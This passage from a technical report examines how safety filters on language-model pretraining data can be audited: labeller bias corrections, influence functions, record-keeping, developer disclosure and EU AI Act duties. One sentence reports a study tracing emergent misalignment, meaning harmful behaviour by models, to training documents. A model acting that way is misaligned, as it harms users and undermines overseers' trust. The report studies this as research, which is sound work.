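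The correction works for any fixed λ even if the automated labeller is biased, so an auditor could use the suspect first labeller. But the human-labelled documents must be a random sample of the group in question, and each group needs its own correction. A correction averaged over all documents would leave most of a dialect bias in place. The method relies on the human labels being correct, so it cannot remove a prejudice that the raters share.

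The method also doesn't always help when there are few human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that the adaptive version, which estimates the best λ from the data, can do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data with n human labels, it improves the estimate only if the correlation between automated and human labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.1 with 102 labels and 0.2 with 27. These thresholds are only rough guides for yes-or-no labels, which are not normally distributed. The risk is greatest for a small group on which the labeller performs badly. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs, given the accuracy of the automated ones.

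*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) applies a related idea to gaps between groups. The method uses the human-labelled cases to predict the missing labels from the classifier's score and other known facts, then averages over the much larger unlabelled set. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of human labels would.

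Their formula for a group's false positive rate also shows when human labels matter most:

false positive rate = (share flagged − share both flagged and harmful) / share harmless

An auditor with access to the corpus knows exactly what share of documents a filter flags. If it flags 19% of the documents in a dialect and at most 1% of them are harmful, the false positive rate must be between 18.2% and 19.2%, and the auditor can calculate this without labelling any flagged pages. If up to 10% could be harmful, the range widens to between 10% and 21%. Because the range is narrow for a group with little harmful text, the auditor can use most of the human labels for that group to measure recall.

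Choosing which documents people check brings a smaller gain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that a selection rule learned during the audit needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection. Selecting the documents on which several language models disagreed worked markedly worse than random selection.

### Working backwards from the model

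Training-data attribution starts from something the model does and looks for the documents responsible. The best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one document had been left out of training:

influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's loss, and its gradient, ∇L, describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the loss over the training data, and in a language model it is so large that researchers can only approximate it. A high positive influence score means that the model would predict the answer less well without the document.

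Attribution cannot rank documents that the filter removed, because the model never trained on them. If the model gives evasive answers about condoms because the filter deleted thousands of pages like the clinic's, attribution will list only documents still in the corpus, perhaps a few prudish advice columns, and the auditor may mistake those for the cause.

A developer who saved the removed documents can partly overcome this problem. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates how a model would change if a given text were added to its training set, for models with up to 52 billion parameters. With this method, an auditor could in principle estimate how the clinic's page would have changed an answer about condoms. One page would probably change very little, and adding up such estimates may not capture the effect of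 losing thousands of similar pages at once.

Influence scores also point to the wrong documents fairly often. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them with pairs of small models. They trained one model in each pair on a full corpus, and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a particular point of grammar or supported particular facts. For each thing that only the first model had learned, they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had been withheld from the second model.

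The best results ranged from 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for words such as "himself". For facts, the best results were at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. For "himself", a keyword search found the right sentences every time. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the most influential sentences for a fact such as the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names in that fact.

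Those paired models also show that removing text does not always remove the ability it supports. Among facts with reasonable support in the corpus, the Wikipedia model got 20.5% right. The model trained without the supporting sentences still got 17.3% right. An auditor who finds that a filter deleted most pages on a subject should check whether the model does worse on that subject before blaming the deletion.

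Attribution is even weaker when the corpus is secret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched an open corpus that probably resembles the models' own for documents linked to harmful behaviour. The paper treats these links as correlations. It notes that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents and retrain, but the researchers lacked the resources to do so.

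### What each level of access allows

An auditor with access only to the model can compare its answers to paired prompts and measure how well it predicts text in different dialects. These tests can show that a distortion exists but rarely identify its cause. Before Welbl and colleagues applied Perspective, their model's loss was already 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. An auditor who saw only the filtered model might blame the filter for the entire gap.

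Guardrails make a distortion harder to trace when the auditor can test only the finished product. Stranisci and colleagues found moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5) between two of their three guardrails and the C4 word list. A product that refuses to discuss a subject may therefore have learned plenty about it but have a guardrail that blocks the answer. An auditor who can run the model without its guardrails can easily tell whether a guardrail is blocking the answer or the model learned little about the subject.

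With access to the second filter, an auditor can measure B's error rates on documents the auditor has chosen and had people label. To separate A's errors from B's, the auditor also needs A or its stored labels. Apertus, the open Swiss model, comes close to offering all of this. Its toxicity classifiers are public (*Apertus*, 2025), and so are the main set of labels used to train them and the weights of Llama 3.1, which produced those labels. But the developers used a fixed quota for each language, so the classifier alone does not determine whether a page was kept. The auditor also needs the cutoff score for that page's language, or must estimate it from a similar collection of web pages.

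An auditor who has the raw documents, the removed documents and the scores from every stage can carry out all seven steps. If the first labeller is closed, however, the auditor can measure its errors but not explain them. Even after Perspective shuts down, a developer who kept the original proxy labels can train a new second filter on them and compare it with the old one. An auditor without those labels has only the scores that someone else saved.

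## The records and access an audit needs

An auditor can compare the stages of a chain only if the developer kept enough material from each one. Most of it is easy to save while the developer builds the filter, but some is impossible to recover later, especially if the first labeller is a commercial service that changes or closes.

### What to keep from each stage

The table lists a minimum record and the question each item answers.

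| Stage | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller | Name, version and date of each query | Which system made the labels, and can anyone run it again? |
| First labeller | Attribute or full prompt, with settings | What quality did it score? |
| First labeller | The exact text sent | Did it read the whole page or only the start? |
| First labeller | Raw scores and the threshold for labels | Would another threshold have changed the labels? |
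| Sample | Sampling method and each page's source | Did the second filter see enough pages of each kind? |
| Human check | Test pages, instructions and individual ratings | Which stage disagrees with people, and on what? |
| Second filter | Weights and text-preparation code | Did it copy an error or add one? |
| Second filter | Score for every page, and the threshold or quota | Why did a particular page stay or go? |
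| Corpus | Random samples of removed and kept pages | What did the filter discard, and what did it miss? |
| Model | The version of the corpus it trained on | Could this filter have affected this model? |

The first labeller's raw scores are the hardest item to replace, because nobody can recover them from the second filter's weights. With the scores, an auditor can look up the 0.83 that the clinic's page received, try another threshold or train a new second filter. Yes-or-no labels are a poor substitute because a page that scored 0.51 can get the same label as one that scored 0.99.

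An audit that covers small groups needs a large sample of removed pages. A sample of 100,000 would include only about 500 pages in a dialect that accounts for 0.5% of removals. The developer should also record each page's probability of being sampled, so that an auditor can weight the results.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone who archives Perspective scores before the shutdown keep a similar but shorter record of the query date, the threshold and, where available, the version. They also want researchers who use a language model to judge toxicity to disclose its settings and system prompt.

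### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier trace how disclosure changed in technical reports up to 2024. The developers of early models such as BERT used sources they trusted and did not filter for harm. Later developers filtered web text and sometimes published the results, as Google did when it released C4 in filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent reports often follow a standard documentation template but describe filtering only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

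Their taxonomy lists 37 models and data-selection methods. For ten of them, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, it records no mention of a filtering strategy, though the developers may still have filtered their data. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so the teams that made them had little reason to describe pretraining data in their reports.

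Later accounts by other researchers are not a reliable substitute for a developer's own record. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that DeepMind used Perspective during Gopher's training, while Arnett and colleagues name SafeSearch as the filter for Gopher's training data. Both statements may be true, since a developer can use one service to filter data and another to measure the results. But an auditor who had read only one account might investigate the wrong service.

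Dolma is one of the survey's exceptions, because its developers released their filtering scripts and results. The public record for Apertus is also nearly complete, but it omits the cut-off score for each language.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the company Reflection published in November 2026, shows how unevenly one team can document two filters. The report runs to more than 150 pages and gives safety filtering of the pretraining data a single paragraph. Its account of the quality filter is much fuller, and that filter is itself a chain of proxy labels:

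1. The team hand-picked a small test set of documents with clear answers, including well-written documents on taboo subjects.
2. It wrote a prompt for a language model and measured the model's agreement with the test set, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.
3. The model labelled several hundred thousand documents, chosen to cover many formats and topics.
4. The team trained a small classifier on those labels. On ordinary web documents, the classifier's scores predicted the language model's labels with an AUC of 0.95.
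5. The team trained models on differently selected text to check that the classifier improved the results.

This account omits the language model's name and the prompt but includes most of what a reader needs to judge the method. The safety paragraph has no comparable figures. The test set's documents on taboo subjects are also relevant to safety, because they test whether the filter would wrongly discard a page like the clinic's. But the team gives results only for the whole set, so a reader can't tell how the classifier did on them.

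The Beam report shows that a team can have the means to measure a safety filter and still describe its filtering only briefly. The report covers one model from one company, so it doesn't support a general claim about disclosure in 2026.

### Ten requirements for a shared tool

A developer with a complete record still depends on whoever runs the first labeller. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern a successor to Perspective themselves. They list ten requirements for it, the first five technical and the rest about governance.

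| Requirement | What the tool's maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation, and fix a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages as input, and report when they are missing |
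| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and rating instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
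| Accountability | Submit to continuous independent audits, and publish the findings and the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

Most of these would help a developer who filters a pretraining corpus. Independence, for instance, would rule out using one tool both to clean the corpus and to grade the model. Contextuality fits less well, because a web page often has no particular target and no earlier messages. For the clinic's page, the type of website would probably be more useful context than the author's identity.

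Hartmann and colleagues discuss four classifiers and conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. They fault OpenAI's moderation endpoint on both requirements because its categories are fixed and its alias can point to a new model. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users supply a written definition of harm, but users seldom track versions of that definition carefully.

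This conclusion is more convincing for validity than for reproducibility. A developer who runs Llama Guard can fix the main weakness the review identifies by saving the weights, prompt and settings, and OpenAI offers the dated version mentioned earlier. But showing that the labels measure the intended kind of harm on web pages takes new human judgements, which records cannot supply. The review does not assess research filters such as HarmFormer, which has both a published policy and a human check.

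Some of the governance already exists in other projects. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open framework for testing language models, gives each test a version number that contributors raise whenever a change would make results no longer comparable. Meta handed Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group that could similarly take over retired tools. Someone would still have to build and pay for the versioned classifiers for each language.

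### Reasons to limit access

A developer could harm people by publishing some of the record. Removed pages may contain private addresses or intimate photographs, and individual ratings become more sensitive when they come with the raters' backgrounds. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements for context and transparency would increase the personal data held about authors, targets and raters, who often belong to groups already exposed to abuse. They note that leaving the texts out of their archive reduces but does not prevent the spread of abusive material, because a record identifier may still lead to the original.

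Releasing even the identifiers of pages that a weapons filter removed is risky. For a biological weapons filter, the list would show someone seeking that knowledge where to find it, and the filter's weights could help them search for more. An auditor may need to examine these pages on the developer's own machines and publish only error rates. The labeller's version, the query dates, the thresholds and the number of removed pages reveal much less, so these risks are a weak reason to withhold those details.

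Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold prompts and weights than to withhold the labeller's name. A carefully tested prompt may have taken months of work, and a rival could copy it immediately. Naming a widely used service reveals less, although it might show that a developer had trained on the provider's output in breach of the provider's terms of use.

Storing a score for every page takes little space. An identifier and one score take about 20 bytes, so scores for the 97 billion web pages that Beam's developers had after removing exact duplicates would take about 2 terabytes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the size of one saved copy of the model's training state as 7.7 terabytes, and the team saved a copy every 250 steps. The team had also attached classifier scores to each page so that it could choose among pages later. Keeping the full text of all removed pages would take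 far more space, but keeping a random sample would not.

Human work costs more. Experts have to label test pages and do so again when language or policies change, and someone has to vet auditors and supervise their access. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposed infrastructure would cost. They point out that research grants usually end long before such a tool stops needing maintenance.

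### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training content. This legal category includes many foundation models.

The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the technical documentation to describe the provenance of the data and the "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". The provider must also explain how it obtained and selected the data and, where applicable, how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The annex does not explicitly require the provider to name a labeller, state a threshold or report an error rate.

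The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can choose to sign, includes a form for this information. Four of the form's fields relate to filtering.

| Field | Recommended length | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider obtained, selected and annotated data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How it cleaned and filtered data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |
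| How it looked for unsuitable sources | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How it addressed identifiable biases | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

The AI Office is the Commission's enforcement body for these models. It and the national authorities must formally request the form to see it, and must keep it confidential. Signatories keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reaches the EU market, which could preserve some facts about a labeller long after the labeller closes. But 1,200 words to describe all of a model's data would leave little room for a labelling policy and none for the scores.

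The first field comes closest to requiring the labeller's name, because providers must describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". A provider could reasonably list Perspective or GPT-4o-mini there. It could also argue that the field covers only annotations on the model's own training data, not labels used only to train a filter. The "model dependencies" field covers only models that the provider modified or fine-tuned. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation unless their model poses what the law calls systemic risk.

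The public summary is mandatory for open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. Providers describe in general terms how they kept illegal content out of the training data, and the template's examples are blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers. They do not have to disclose internal practices or trade secrets, so a sentence as general as Gemma's would probably be enough.

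Much of what a toxicity or pornography filter removes is also legal. In that part of the summary, a provider could describe its filter for child sexual abuse material and leave out the one that discarded the clinic's page. If it used only part of a large public dataset, it must indicate its "general approach" to selecting that part, but this description could cover a toxicity filter in a few words. The provider reports the size of the training data after processing, so readers can't calculate how much the filters removed.

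In the summary's section on synthetic data, providers name the AI models whose output they trained on. The European Commission excludes models that a provider used only "to clean or enrich data". Under that rule, a developer who followed the method in *Safety Pretraining* would probably have to name the model that rewrote the flagged pages, because the new model trains on the rewritten text. The developer would not have to name GPT-4o-mini, whose labels helped determine which pages to rewrite.

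A provider therefore does not have to name a proxy labeller in public, and these texts do not clearly require it to name one in its confidential documentation either. The AI Office could probably get the name by asking, since signatories of the code agree to supply any additional information the office needs for its tasks. The code gives outside researchers no equivalent right.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access to them where necessary, and order corrections, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies that build on a model can complain to the office about inadequate documentation. The maximum fine for a missing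 or deficient public summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Questions about safety could extend to data filtering, but the public may never see the answers because of the confidentiality rules.
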